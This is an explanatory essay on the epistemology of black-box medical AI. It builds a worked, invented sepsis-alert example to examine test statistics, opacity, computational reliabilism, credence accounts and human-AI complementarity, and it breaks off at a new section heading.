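# Can doctors justifiably trust black-box medical AI? Reliability, statistical inference and safety assurance

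## How a clinical prediction model is built and tested, and why it is called a black box

A clinical prediction model is software that takes data about a patient, such as blood results or a scan, and returns an estimate, such as the chance of an infection or the most likely diagnosis. Developers build many of these models with machine learning, which means adjusting a mathematical function on past cases until it performs a task well by some chosen measure. Many of the resulting functions are black boxes, meaning that people can observe the inputs and outputs, but nobody, including the developers, can understand in medically meaningful terms how the function gets from one to the other. Regulators have approved medical AI systems at an increasing rate over the past five to ten years, as Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) report in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, and clinical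 use, though still at an early stage, has grown steeply since 2018.

A doctor may therefore have to make a decision about a patient when the model gives her an output but no reasons for it. Philosophers and safety engineers disagree about whether she has good grounds to believe the output and, if she does, whether those are also good grounds to treat. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how people build and test such a model.

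### Training and testing a sepsis alert

An invented hospital uses software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Doctors try to start antibiotics early. On the first evening of every admission, the software takes 50 measurements from the patient's record (temperature, heart rate, white cell count, lactate, age and so on) and computes the risk that the patient will develop sepsis during the stay. If the predicted risk is 15% or higher, an alert appears on the ward's screen. Tonight it appears for a 71-year-old woman who came in for bowel surgery and has a predicted risk of 31%. She has no fever and feels all right, and the screen doesn't show why her predicted risk is high.

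The developers began with the records of 50,000 past admissions. Each record held the 50 measurements and a label, sepsis or no sepsis, which clinicians had assigned afterwards from the chart. The developers set 10,000 records aside and used the other 40,000 for training. Write the model as $p = f(x; w)$, where $x$ stands for one patient's measurements, $w$ for the model's adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights) and $p$ for the predicted risk. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. For each record a program computes $p$ and compares it with the label by means of a loss function, a formula that yields a large number for a bad prediction. A common choice is

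$$L = -[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the patient had sepsis and 0 if not. For a patient who did have sepsis, a prediction of 10% costs 2.30 and a prediction of 80% costs 0.22. The program then works out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would have reduced the loss, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After many passes through the 40,000 records the predictions fit the labels fairly well. At no point has anybody written down a rule about sepsis.

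A function with enough weights can reproduce the labels of 40,000 training patients almost perfectly, partly by fitting coincidences in their records, and still fail on the next patient, so the developers kept 10,000 records back as a test set. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, describe the same practice, in which developers train a system on thousands of data points and measure its accuracy on different ones that people have already labelled. Accuracy here means agreement with those labels. No single laboratory test settles whether a patient has sepsis, so if the clinicians who read the charts tended to overlook it in some group of patients, a model that overlooks it in the same group will score well.

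### What the test figures mean for one alert

Of the 10,000 patients in the test set, 600 had sepsis, or 6%. With the threshold at 15%, the results look like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| No sepsis | 940 | 8,460 | 9,400 |
| Total | 1,420 | 8,580 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 480 of 600, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model leaves alone, 8,460 of 9,400, or 90%. Both figures sound respectable, and neither answers the doctor's question, because both start from knowing whether the patient has sepsis, and she starts from the alert. What she needs is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are right. That is 480 of 1,420, about 34%. Two alerts in three are false. Written with the prevalence (the 6%), the sum is

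$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.80 \times 0.06}{0.80 \times 0.06 + 0.10 \times 0.94} = \frac{0.048}{0.142} \approx 0.34$$

False alarms outnumber correct alerts because a tenth of the 9,400 patients without sepsis is 940, while four-fifths of the 600 with it is only 480. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The alert is right about 8,940 of the 10,000 patients, or 89.4%, but a program that never raised an alert would be right about 9,400, or 94%.

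Somebody chose the 15% threshold; the model did not learn it in training. Suppose that raising it to 25% reduces the number of septic patients the model catches from 480 to 360, and the number of false alerts from 940 to 376. Nearly half of all alerts would then be right, but the model would miss 120 more septic patients. No amount of data can settle which threshold is better, because that depends on how bad a missed infection is compared with a needless course of antibiotics.

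Developers of real products make the same choice, sometimes to an extreme. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) describes an approved system that sorts chest X-rays, writes the report itself when it classes a scan as normal, and passes the others to radiologists. On roughly 10,000 X-rays from Finland, it had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%. It missed about 2 in every 1,000 abnormal scans and sent nearly two-thirds of the normal ones to a radiologist. A sepsis alert with that specificity would be unbearable, because it would produce some 6,000 false alerts per 10,000 admissions. For X-rays the trade-off is sensible, because a false alarm only means that a radiologist reads a scan they would have had to read without the system.

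The score of 31% also needs to be checked for calibration. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so about 31 in 100 test patients with scores near 31% should turn out to have sepsis. Sensitivity and specificity cannot reveal poor calibration. If every score and the alert threshold were halved, the same patients would trigger the alert, so both measures would stay the same even though every predicted probability had changed. If the doctor knows only that the alert fired, her best estimate of the probability that the woman on the ward has sepsis is 34%. If she also knows the score, and the model is well calibrated, it is 31%. Both numbers describe groups of patients whose outputs resemble this woman's, whereas a colleague could point to a finding in the woman herself, such as a rising lactate.

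### Kinds of opacity

Developers can build an alert that does allow such an answer. In logistic regression, a method long used in medical prediction, each measurement has a single weight. If the weight on lactate is 0.4, each extra unit of lactate multiplies the odds of sepsis by $e^{0.4}$, about 1.5, when the other measurements stay the same. A logistic regression model with only a few measurements is interpretable, meaning that a person can follow its calculation directly.

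The invented hospital's alert is a neural network. Its 50 measurements feed 100 intermediate nodes, each of which computes a weighted sum and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. Those nodes feed another 100, which feed the output. The network has 15,100 weights (5,000 + 10,000 + 100), not counting some added constants, and is tiny by current standards.

An engineer can print every weight in the model and, with a calculator and enough time, work out the woman's 31% by hand, but he still won't know why her risk is high. The weight between node 12 of one layer and node 58 of the next might be −0.37, for example. Training chose that value because it helped to reduce the loss, and nobody can say what it stands for in medicine.

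Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque when a person cannot know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. Durán and Jongsma illustrate this by imagining an algorithm halted in mid-run. They write that no human could account for the state of its variables at that moment, reconstruct the earlier states or predict the later ones, because human memory is small and human calculation is slow. This is too strong for the invented network, whose states a person could work out with a week of arithmetic, but it is clearly right for a network with hundreds of millions of weights. As networks grow, their steps stop being meaningful to people long before they become impossible to trace, and doctors are bothered by the loss of meaning.

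People also call systems opaque for reasons unrelated to networks. Burrell's *How the machine thinks*, an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes opacity caused by corporate or state secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the characteristics of machine learning and the scale at which it works. All three could affect the sepsis alert. A contract or a law can force the vendor to disclose weights it treats as a trade secret, and a course will help a doctor who has never studied statistics. Even then, she would know only as much as the vendor's engineers, who cannot explain the 31% either. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) applies "black box" both to functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and to proprietary ones, so even a simple formula counts if it is proprietary. The philosophical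 dispute is mostly about functions that are too complicated to comprehend.

Hatherley and colleagues borrow another distinction from Anders Søgaard, between inference opacity and training opacity. A model has inference opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output, because it has more weights than a person can hold in short-term memory. A doctor on the ward faces this problem. A model has training opacity when experts cannot say how the training data produced its weights, because learning algorithms are sensitive to small changes in the data, even to the order of the records. Training again on the same 40,000 records in a different order could produce a network with nearly identical test figures but quite different weights, which scores the same woman at 12% and triggers nothing. Training opacity is a problem for an investigator who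 wants to know whether one clinic's bad records spoiled the model.

### Trust, reliance and justification

Hatherley and colleagues, following Maya Krishnan, list several worries about how black-box models could harm doctors' work. Clinicians may fail to notice bias in an output, and when they disagree with one, they have no rational way to resolve the disagreement. Philosophers have argued most about what Krishnan calls the justification problem, the claim that clinicians are not justified in accepting an output if they cannot understand the reasoning behind it. Whether that claim is true depends on what "accepting" and "justified" mean.

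*Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, by Hatherley, uses two cases to distinguish trust from reliance, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. Stan, a burglar, has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month and relies on her to do so again. Brendan, who is chronically ill, goes to the GP who has looked after him for 15 years, confident that she will find some way to relieve his pain. Both men predict what someone will do, but only Brendan trusts the person. Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance. For Annette Baier, it is reliance on the other person's good will. For Russell Hardin, it is the belief that the other person takes one's interests into account because they are one's own. Others say that relying on people means predicting what they will do, while trusting them means judging what they ought to do. A sepsis model has neither good will nor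 obligations, so Hatherley concludes that, on any of these accounts, people can rely on it but cannot trust it.

Other writers use "trust" more loosely. Starke and colleagues, a panel of 18 experts from several fields, report that computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists have no common definition of trust in AI. *Of Opaque Oracles* uses the case of AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, to argue that scientists can depend on an opaque system without trust being involved. Hatherley's point seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the doctor can reasonably rely on the alert. When Durán and Jongsma write of trusting a result, they are defending reasonable reliance on it.

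The clinician might rely on the alert when deciding what to believe or what to do. Epistemic justification is having good grounds for believing something, and normative justification is having good grounds for acting. In an example from *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), an algorithm's diagnosis may give a clinician good grounds to believe that a patient has cancer, but not, by itself, good grounds to administer chemotherapy. On the ward the gap is wider, because the alert supports only the belief that the woman has about a one-in-three chance of sepsis. Whether that chance justifies antibiotics depends on their side effects, how fast she could deteriorate and what she wants. Véliz and colleagues add that belief and action can be hard to separate, since a diagnostic algorithm may have assumptions about the "normal" body built into it. The 15%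 threshold is a small example, because the alert looks like a statement of fact but depends partly on somebody's judgement about how many missed cases are acceptable.

Internalists in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, hold that a belief is justified only if the believer can inspect the grounds for it. Externalists hold that it can be enough for the grounds to exist, for example if the belief came from a process that usually yields truths, whether or not the believer knows this. Suppose two doctors both accept the 31%. Dr Adeyemi has read the test report and knows the figures in the table. Dr Brandt started this morning, knows nothing about the software and believes whatever is on the screen. The model is equally good in both cases. A strict externalist can count both beliefs as justified, but an internalist will accept only Adeyemi's and say Brandt is lucky that the hospital bought a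 decent product. Externalists reply that small children know many things by sight without any idea how reliable eyes are.

Adeyemi's position is more instructive for black boxes. She can inspect her grounds, but they concern the model's record over 10,000 other people. She is no better able than Brandt to say what about this woman produced a score of 31%.

### How the dispute began

The current debate took shape in 2019. The philosopher Alex John London wrote that year, in a passage Hatherley quotes, that if the goal is to secure trust, a system's accuracy relative to the viable alternatives must be a central concern. Rudin, whose paper came out in a journal the same year, argued instead that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and stop attaching explanations to black boxes.

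Durán and Jongsma replied to Rudin in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in March 2021. They defended computational reliabilism, the view that a result is justified if a reliable computational process produced it, even if no one can inspect that process. Durán and Nico Formanek had earlier developed the view for computer simulations. Durán and Jongsma claimed only that reliability justifies believing a result, and said that a doctor needs more than that to act on it.

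Commentaries on Durán and Jongsma's paper followed within weeks. Véliz and colleagues doubted that an algorithm reliable in one place and year stays reliable in others. They also noted that the paper presented reliability as sufficient without transparency, yet called transparency necessary. In *Transparent AI* (2021), Mishra likewise read Durán and Jongsma as holding that efforts at transparency are necessary but not sufficient. *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap* (2021) addressed accountability. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma defended reliabilism as an alternative to transparency. They acknowledged that their list of reliability indicators, the kinds of outside evidence that a process is reliable, was neither complete nor ranked. They also agreed with two of the commentaries that nobody had yet settled how much weight a black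 box should carry in treatment decisions.

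## The case that a reliable record justifies trust without seeing inside the model

Dr Adeyemi believes the 31% because of how the alert performed on 10,000 other patients. Philosophers were debating whether such grounds can justify a belief long before hospitals had this software. In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed the view now called process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs in the relevant circumstances. Recognising a friend's face in good light is such a process, unlike guessing.

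Medicine already relies on some judgments and treatments because of their record, without a full explanation of how they work. An experienced nurse may quickly see that a patient is getting worse, and usually be right, without being able to say what she noticed. Doctors also prescribe some drugs because trials show they work, although nobody fully understands how. If a good record is enough in those cases, it seems odd to demand more of software.

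Computational reliabilism applies Goldman's idea to computed results. Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for Trust* (2018) used it for simulations, and Durán has since extended it to machine learning. He modifies Goldman's view because people already take sight and memory to be reliable, but nobody is entitled to assume the same of a new algorithm. In his unpublished manuscript *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, the central task is therefore to find out what entitles anyone to call an algorithm reliable.

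### The argument against having to look inside

Durán and Jongsma apply the view to medicine with an argument that has four premises:

1. Nobody can survey a black-box algorithm, that is, follow its steps closely enough to check them.
2. An algorithm that explains the black box is itself opaque, so it cannot supply the missing reasons.
3. People can show from outside that the black box is reliable.
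4. A belief in a result is justified if a reliable process produced the result.

If all four claims are true, a doctor can be justified in believing an output that no one can trace. The claim about surveying is hard to deny for a large network, because human memory and calculation are limited. The claim about explaining algorithms is more contentious.

Durán and Jongsma use "transparency" to mean adding a second algorithm that relates a black box's results to things its users recognise. For a black box that sorts photographs of moles into melanomas, other cancers and harmless spots, the second algorithm could relate each result to features a dermatologist recognises, such as the mole's size, shape and colour, and display the relation as a heatmap or a decision tree. LIME is a program of this kind that explains single predictions. If a model predicts flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache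 as counting for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it.

A doctor who sees this display has reasons that look medical. Durán and Jongsma reply that she has only an appealing picture and an unjustified belief that it matches what the black box did. The second algorithm may have left out a variable that mattered or grouped cases in a misleading way. To rule that out, she would have to see inside it, which would require a third algorithm, and so on. They later called this the "algorithm regress".

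The regress is a serious problem for anyone who treats a heatmap as proof, but it doesn't apply to Rudin's proposal, because an interpretable model needs no second algorithm to explain it. If the sepsis alert were a short logistic regression, Adeyemi could read the weight on lactate directly from the model. Against Rudin, Durán and Jongsma only ask whether building interpretable algorithms would defeat the purpose of having AI at all. The answer depends on how much accuracy, if any, a hospital would give up by choosing an interpretable model, which is an empirical question.

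The regress argument also conflicts with reliabilism. If a doctor may believe a black box because of its good record, she may believe an explaining algorithm for the same reason. Researchers could measure the algorithm's record by running it on test models whose workings they know and counting how often it finds the right variables. The regress starts only if the explaining algorithm must itself be transparent before it can justify anything, and reliabilists reject that requirement. The argument still supports the weaker but useful claim that an explanation whose accuracy nobody has checked gives a doctor no grounds for belief.

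Durán and Jongsma imagine dose-AI, a black box that calculates chemotherapy doses for different types of cancer. The staff cannot follow the calculation, but on this view they are still justified in believing that a given dose is right, because dose-AI is reliable and most of its results are trustworthy. The argument is incomplete until someone explains what makes dose-AI reliable without appealing to its inner workings.

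### Four kinds of evidence from outside

Durán and Jongsma take four reliability indicators from Durán and Formanek, one of which is verification and validation. Developers verify a program by comparing its solutions with known ones, and validate it by comparing its results with experimental data. A hospital could verify dose-AI on simple cases that pharmacists have worked out by hand, and validate it against what happened to patients at various doses. The 10,000 records that the sepsis alert's developers held back are validation data.

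Robustness analysis checks whether a result depends on core features of a model or is an artefact, for instance of a poor idealisation. It can reveal problems that ordinary accuracy tests do not detect. If the developers retrained the sepsis network 20 times, each time with the records in a different order, the 71-year-old woman's score might vary between 8% and 40% while sensitivity and specificity hardly changed. The doctor would then have much less reason to believe her score of 31%.

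Another indicator is the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. This history covers methods as well as products, because programmers tend to keep practices that worked and drop those that failed. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, gives the example of Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software faults led to radiation overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, the error messages were cryptic, the operators lacked the training to respond to them, and the machine had no safety mechanism independent of the software. A hospital could have discovered all of these defects without understanding how the software made its calculations.

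Expert knowledge covers the judgements of the people who build, assess and approve a system. Durán and Jongsma are most interested in this indicator because medicine depends heavily on experts and a system's reliability varies between institutions. Their example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments and was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

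They acknowledge that Durán and Formanek chose these indicators for simulations, and that medical AI would require adjusting some and adding others. (Critics say that evidence suited to simulations does not fit machine learning at all.) In their reply to commentators, they accept one candidate indicator, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each output, but say it would not be enough alone.

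### Why accuracy did not suffice

By 2025 Durán thought that technical tests were far from sufficient on their own. His example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network sorted the faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", and scored 0.954 on a standard measure called the area under the ROC curve. Durán reads this as being right about 95% of the time. Strictly, it means that the network will rate a randomly chosen "criminal" photograph higher than a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one about 95% of the time.

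Wu and Zhang also retrained the network on the same faces with randomly assigned labels. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance level, which suggested that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán says the network looked reliable by most technical standards, but he denies that its output could justify believing that a person is a criminal. He calls this kind of work "just a bunch of data analysis". Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in the network is connected to what researchers know about crime.

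In the revised account he sorts the indicators into three types. The right-hand column applies them to the sepsis alert.

| Type of indicator | What it covers | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Validation, benchmarks, treatment of errors, tests on unfamiliar data | The test table, calibration, repeated retraining |
| Computer-based scientific practice | Expert knowledge, and links to accepted theories and categories | Labels that follow an accepted definition of sepsis |
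| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication, acceptance or rejection by scientists and the public | Published results from other hospitals, open argument about false alarms |

A system can do well on the first two rows and still need the third. BenevolentAI, a program that searches biomedical data and research papers, drew on a great deal of established biology to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19 symptoms. Other researchers then pointed out that the drug could weaken the body's antiviral defences and harm patients with poor immunity, and the team that used the program accepted that its result held only under certain conditions. Durán thinks this debate among scientists contributed to the program's reliability.

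The debate improved what people knew about baricitinib, but the program had made the same suggestion before anyone objected to it. Durán's chapter leaves room for two ideas of reliability. On one, an algorithm is reliable if most of its outputs are true, and the indicators are evidence of this. On the other, an algorithm is reliable because people specified, coded and maintained it in accordance with the indicators. The difference matters for the face classifier, which was reliable if reliability means agreeing with most of the labels. Durán's verdict makes most sense if "this person is a criminal" is a bigger claim than a test against those labels could support. A sepsis model tested against chart labels has a milder form of the same weakness.

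Durán also changed his mind about what reliability is. In the manuscript he described his view as frequentist, meaning that reliability was how often an algorithm had been right. In the chapter he prefers propensity, a tendency to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including future ones. An alert could be right about its first 50 patients by luck without having this tendency. Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so doctors still have to infer it from the record and the other indicators.

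It is harder to say who is justified. According to the chapter, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. On that view, Dr Brandt, who believes whatever is on the screen, is as justified as Dr Adeyemi, who has read the test report. In the manuscript, though, Durán writes that people are justified when they have identified the appropriate indicators, which Adeyemi has done and Brandt has not. The evidence is outside the algorithm on both versions, but the manuscript's version also requires the doctor to have it. A hospital would surely want the manuscript's version, which concedes something to the internalists.

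### Degrees of belief in a system

Another reliabilist account distinguishes the two doctors more clearly. In *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, Ferrario (2024) examines how confident a user should be that a system is trustworthy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this degree of belief a credence. He defines trustworthiness as a set of measurable properties that the designers commit to, such as accuracy, fairness and safety, and he expects it to decline after installation as the world changes.

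Suppose a vendor installs identical copies of the sepsis alert in 20 hospitals and sets a minimum standard for them. Two years later 14 of the copies still meet it. If nothing distinguishes one hospital from another, the objective probability that a given copy is trustworthy is about 0.7, and a doctor whose credence is 0.7 has it exactly right. She might have got there by luck, however. For Ferrario her credence is justified only if it results from a way of assessing systems that usually brings people close to the objective probability. With $c$ for the credence, $r$ for the objective probability and $\varepsilon$ for the permitted gap, close means

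$$|c - r| \le \varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, any credence from 0.6 to 0.8 is accurate enough. Adeyemi bases hers on the test report, an outside audit and colleagues' complaints. Brandt's is near 1 for any software the hospital buys, so he will be badly wrong whenever a system has deteriorated. For Ferrario, Brandt's confidence is unjustified even when the algorithm is excellent, because Ferrario evaluates the user's method of assessment, whereas Durán and Jongsma evaluate the algorithm.

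Ferrario also proposes a way to score that method. The score is the average of all users' closeness, for instance $1 - |c - r|$, divided by $1 + \varepsilon$. If $r$ is 0.7, two doctors with credences of 0.9 and 0.6 have closeness scores of 0.8 and 0.9, which average 0.85. The method then scores 0.77 with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and 0.85 with $\varepsilon$ at zero, although the doctors' credences are the same. Two hospitals could therefore compare their scores only if they had agreed on $\varepsilon$ beforehand.

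The bigger problem is that nobody knows $r$. Ferrario says its use is primarily theoretical, and suggests that researchers estimate it from a system's malfunctions, retrainings and past measurements. He also grants that his account has the limitations of other externalist theories. Even if Adeyemi's confidence of 0.7 in the alert is well founded, she still needs the test figures to work out how likely her patient is to have sepsis.

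### Rating the doctor and the software together

Patients usually get the judgement of a doctor who has looked at a model's output, rather than the output itself, so Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, propose assessing the doctor and the model together. The relevant record is then that of a person and an AI system working together on a fixed kind of task under a fixed protocol. A patient or regulator is justified in accepting their joint prediction if that process is reliable.

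The new indicator they add is complementarity, which a pair achieves when it does better than either member would alone. If $L$ is the error on one set of cases, the condition is

$$L_{\text{pair}} < \min(L_{\text{human}}, L_{\text{AI}})$$

The sepsis alert was wrong about 1,060 of the 10,000 test patients. Suppose doctors would have been wrong about 900 of them without the alert and 800 with it. That would be complementarity, because doctors using the alert would make fewer errors than either doctors or the alert alone. If doctors using the alert had instead made 950 errors, they would have done better than the alert alone but worse than doctors without it.

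Ferrario and colleagues treat past complementarity as evidence of reliability, but as neither necessary nor sufficient for it. No pair could outperform software that never made a mistake, yet a doctor who deferred to that software would be following a reliable process. A poor doctor and a poor model can also do slightly better together than either does alone and still be poor. In the sepsis example, the pair is complementary with 800 errors, but a program that never raised an alert would be wrong about only 600 patients. Counting errors is a bad measure here, since it treats a missed infection and a false alarm as equally serious. But someone told only that the pair was complementary would not know any of this.

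An improvement can also take too many resources to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that an institution should state how large an improvement it wants for each unit of resources it uses. If using the alert properly takes 500 extra hours of staff time and prevents 100 errors, the hospital prevents 0.2 errors per extra hour. That is inefficient for a hospital that requires 0.25 but acceptable for one that requires 0.1. Ferrario and colleagues regard the choice of that figure as a judgement the institution has to defend.

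The evidence for complementarity is discouraging. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of more than 100 studies, in which people with AI support often did better than people alone but on average did not beat whichever was better, the person or the AI. On prediction tasks, which include diagnosis, they did clearly worse on average than the better of the two. Explanations and displays of the model's confidence did not reliably help. Hospitals will therefore often fail to find complementarity and have to rely on the other indicators. Under the proposal, a mediocre model can still be part of a reliable process if the protocol limits its influence, for example by sending every doubtful output to a second reader.

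### How reliable is reliable enough?

None of these versions comes with a minimum level of reliability. The formula that Durán and Jongsma quote from Durán and Formanek compares two chances that the next set of results will be trustworthy:

$$P(\text{trustworthy} \mid \text{reliable system}) > P(\text{trustworthy} \mid \text{unreliable process, lucky so far})$$

The formula distinguishes a reliable record from a run of luck, since an earlier lucky success is no reason to expect another. But an oncologist can't use it to judge whether dose-AI is good enough. If dose-AI gave the right dose 60% of the time, and a process that had merely been lucky gave it 50% of the time, the formula would hold even though four patients in ten would get the wrong dose. The informal statement that a reliable system is right "most of the time" is stricter, but a system could meet it by being right just over half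 the time.

Defenders can reasonably say that no single required level of reliability would suit both chemotherapy dosing and sorting patients' files. In their 2021 reply, Durán and Jongsma speak of different degrees of trust, which depend on the merits of the indicators. Durán also says that an indicator's weight depends on the context and the stakes, and that his account offers no absolute assurances. The required level therefore has to come from somewhere else. Ferrario and colleagues take a step towards supplying it by including acceptable trade-offs between kinds of error in what makes a prediction adequate. That is sensible, but someone must then decide how bad each error would be before anyone can call a system reliable, so the epistemic question depends on the practical one.

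Counting correct results also ignores the size of errors. A dose that is 2% too high and a dose that is ten times too high each count as one error. Paul Humphreys has objected along these lines that a few egregious errors can damage a system's standing, however rare they are. Durán (2025) discusses this objection in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*.

Whether or not the woman develops sepsis, her outcome can't show that the model's 31% estimate was wrong. The appropriate test for a model that outputs probabilities is calibration over many patients. Ferrario and colleagues list calibrated confidence estimates among their indicators. This indicator suits the sepsis alert much better than the 2021 formula does.

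### Whether transparency is needed after all

Véliz and colleagues were right that Durán and Jongsma contradict themselves about transparency. In the abstract of their 2021 paper, they write that computational reliabilism "does not require transparency", but they later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. If transparency is necessary, and the regress shows that nobody can achieve it, then no black box could ever count as reliable and their argument would defeat itself.

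The most charitable reading is that they meant transparency is useful but not necessary. Their reply to commentators supports this reading, since they insist that reliabilism is a genuine alternative and does not require opening the algorithm. Durán likewise says in his 2025 chapter that justification does not depend on showing a model's internal mechanisms, and Ferrario and colleagues describe access to internal properties as one of several contributors, often an optional one. The view that needs an answer today is therefore that looking inside may add to the evidence of reliability, but a good case can be made without it.

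Ramón Alvarado disputes even this in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024). Ferrario and colleagues single out his objections as recent and worth answering. They report that he stresses the importance of a system's internal properties and the difficulty of diagnosing failures from outside. They reply that monitoring after installation, rules for escalating doubtful cases and control of software updates can make failures detectable and allow people to act on them. These measures would probably work for detecting failures. If the sepsis alert began to miss patients after the laboratory changed its lactate test, a monthly audit could reveal the missed cases but would not identify the cause, and the hospital might have to switch the alert off until someone found it.

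Durán's favourite comparison, with the microscope, both supports and weakens his case. He says people trust a microscope because its makers built and calibrated it by the laws of optics, because the observer has the right background knowledge, and because a scientific community can accept or reject what the observer reports. Most of this evidence is outside the instrument, as he wants. But some people do understand how a microscope forms an image, and his reasons for trusting it include the laws of optics.

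### Which process has the record?

Reliabilists have to specify which kind of process they are rating, a difficulty epistemologists call the generality problem. Any event belongs to many kinds of process. The alert for the woman on the ward was produced by a neural network, by this network in this hospital, and by this network used on elderly patients after bowel surgery. Each of these processes has its own success rate, and the definition of reliabilism doesn't determine which one to use.

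The problem appears even within the test table. The model was correct for 89.4% of all patients, 98.6% of those without an alert (8,460 of 8,580) and 34% of those with one. Adeyemi needs the figure for alerts, and by that figure the process is wrong more often than not.

Ferrario and colleagues deal with part of this by defining an algorithm's reliability relative to a task, across the kinds of cases in which people use it for that task. They also hold the software and the protocol fixed and treat each consultation as one instance of the process. This rules out the less plausible options, such as rating the alert by the success of neural networks in general. They say that several classic objections to reliabilism have been rebutted, citing papers by Beebe and Comesaña, both on the generality problem, but they don't add a solution of their own.

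Durán answers that an algorithm may be only locally reliable. Watson for Oncology succeeded in the United States, although he notes reports that many of the claims made for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched, or nearly matched, the local doctors' best judgement. The local doctors may also have been wrong, so a mismatch is weaker evidence of unreliability than a bad outcome for the patient. If reliability is local, a hospital in Copenhagen should check how well the program performs there. This is good advice, and it means giving up the assumption that a system with a reliable record in one place will be reliable elsewhere.

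It also leaves open how finely to divide the record. Ferrario and colleagues ask for separate results for relevant subgroups, because a good average can hide a group for whom a system works badly. One could keep dividing as long as each division changes the figures. Suppose that 40 of the alerts in the test set were for patients who had just had bowel surgery and had no fever, and that 6 of them (15%) had sepsis. That is less than half the rate for alerts in general, so the division matters. Suppose also that 9 of the 40 were women over 70, and that 2 of them (22%) had sepsis. This group is most like the patient on the ward, but it is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 60%. Adeyemi can get a more precise estimate from this record only by including patients who differ from this woman in ways that matter.

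## The case that reliability does not settle what a doctor may do

Suppose Dr Adeyemi accepts that the woman's chance of sepsis is about 31%. She still can't decide from that number alone whether to start antibiotics tonight. Durán and Jongsma agree that a justified belief is not enough, and they show why with an example from newborn care.

### One warning, two careful doctors

An algorithm predicts that a preterm baby has an increased risk of late-onset sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because they consider the side effects of antibiotics proportionate only once the baby is certain to be developing the infection. Both groups believe they are putting safety first. The first will treat some babies who would never have become ill, and the second will treat some infections late that they could have prevented. According to Durán and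 Jongsma, the clinical data can support either decision.

Some simple arithmetic shows how both groups can accept the same prediction. Let $B$ be the benefit of starting antibiotics now, rather than at the first symptoms, for a baby who will develop sepsis. Let $H$ be the harm that antibiotics do to a baby who won't. If the risk is $p$, treating now is better on balance when

$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

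Suppose the algorithm puts a baby's risk at 20%. A doctor who thinks $B$ is nine times as large as $H$ will treat at any risk above 10%, so she will give this baby antibiotics. A doctor who thinks $B$ is only three times as large will wait, because her threshold is 25%. Both have read the output correctly. Insisting on certainty, as the cautious doctors in the example do, seems too strict, since the first symptoms don't make an infection certain either. The two doctors would rarely disagree if an algorithm gave almost every baby a risk near 0 or 100%, but the adult sepsis alert is far from that accurate, since two in three of its alarms are false.

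For the woman on the ward, the same formula favours antibiotics if early treatment helps a septic patient more than 2.2 times as much as needless treatment harms a patient without sepsis. Many doctors would say it does, unless she had once had a severe reaction to the drug. A blood test does so little harm that a much lower risk of sepsis would justify it. The alert could therefore justify testing a patient even when it did not justify treating her.

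Durán and Jongsma also write that a doctor is not morally justified in giving a treatment without reliable knowledge that it is likely to benefit the patient. Taken literally, this would rule out giving antibiotics to a patient with a sepsis score of 31%, because most patients with that score don't have sepsis. A better requirement is that the expected benefit outweigh the expected harm.

None of this so far depends on opacity. If the hospital replaced the network with a short logistic regression that had the same test results but weights Adeyemi could read, two careful doctors could still disagree about antibiotics. Durán and Jongsma themselves say that doctors must interpret clinical findings whether or not the method is opaque. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, makes the same point about a patient called Hannah, who may reject a treatment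 because it would stop her doing something she loves, or because of her religion. No prediction, however accurate, can support a decision about Hannah until someone adds what matters to her. A critic of black boxes therefore has to show that opacity makes it harder to get from a justified belief to a justified action.

### Value judgements inside a recommendation

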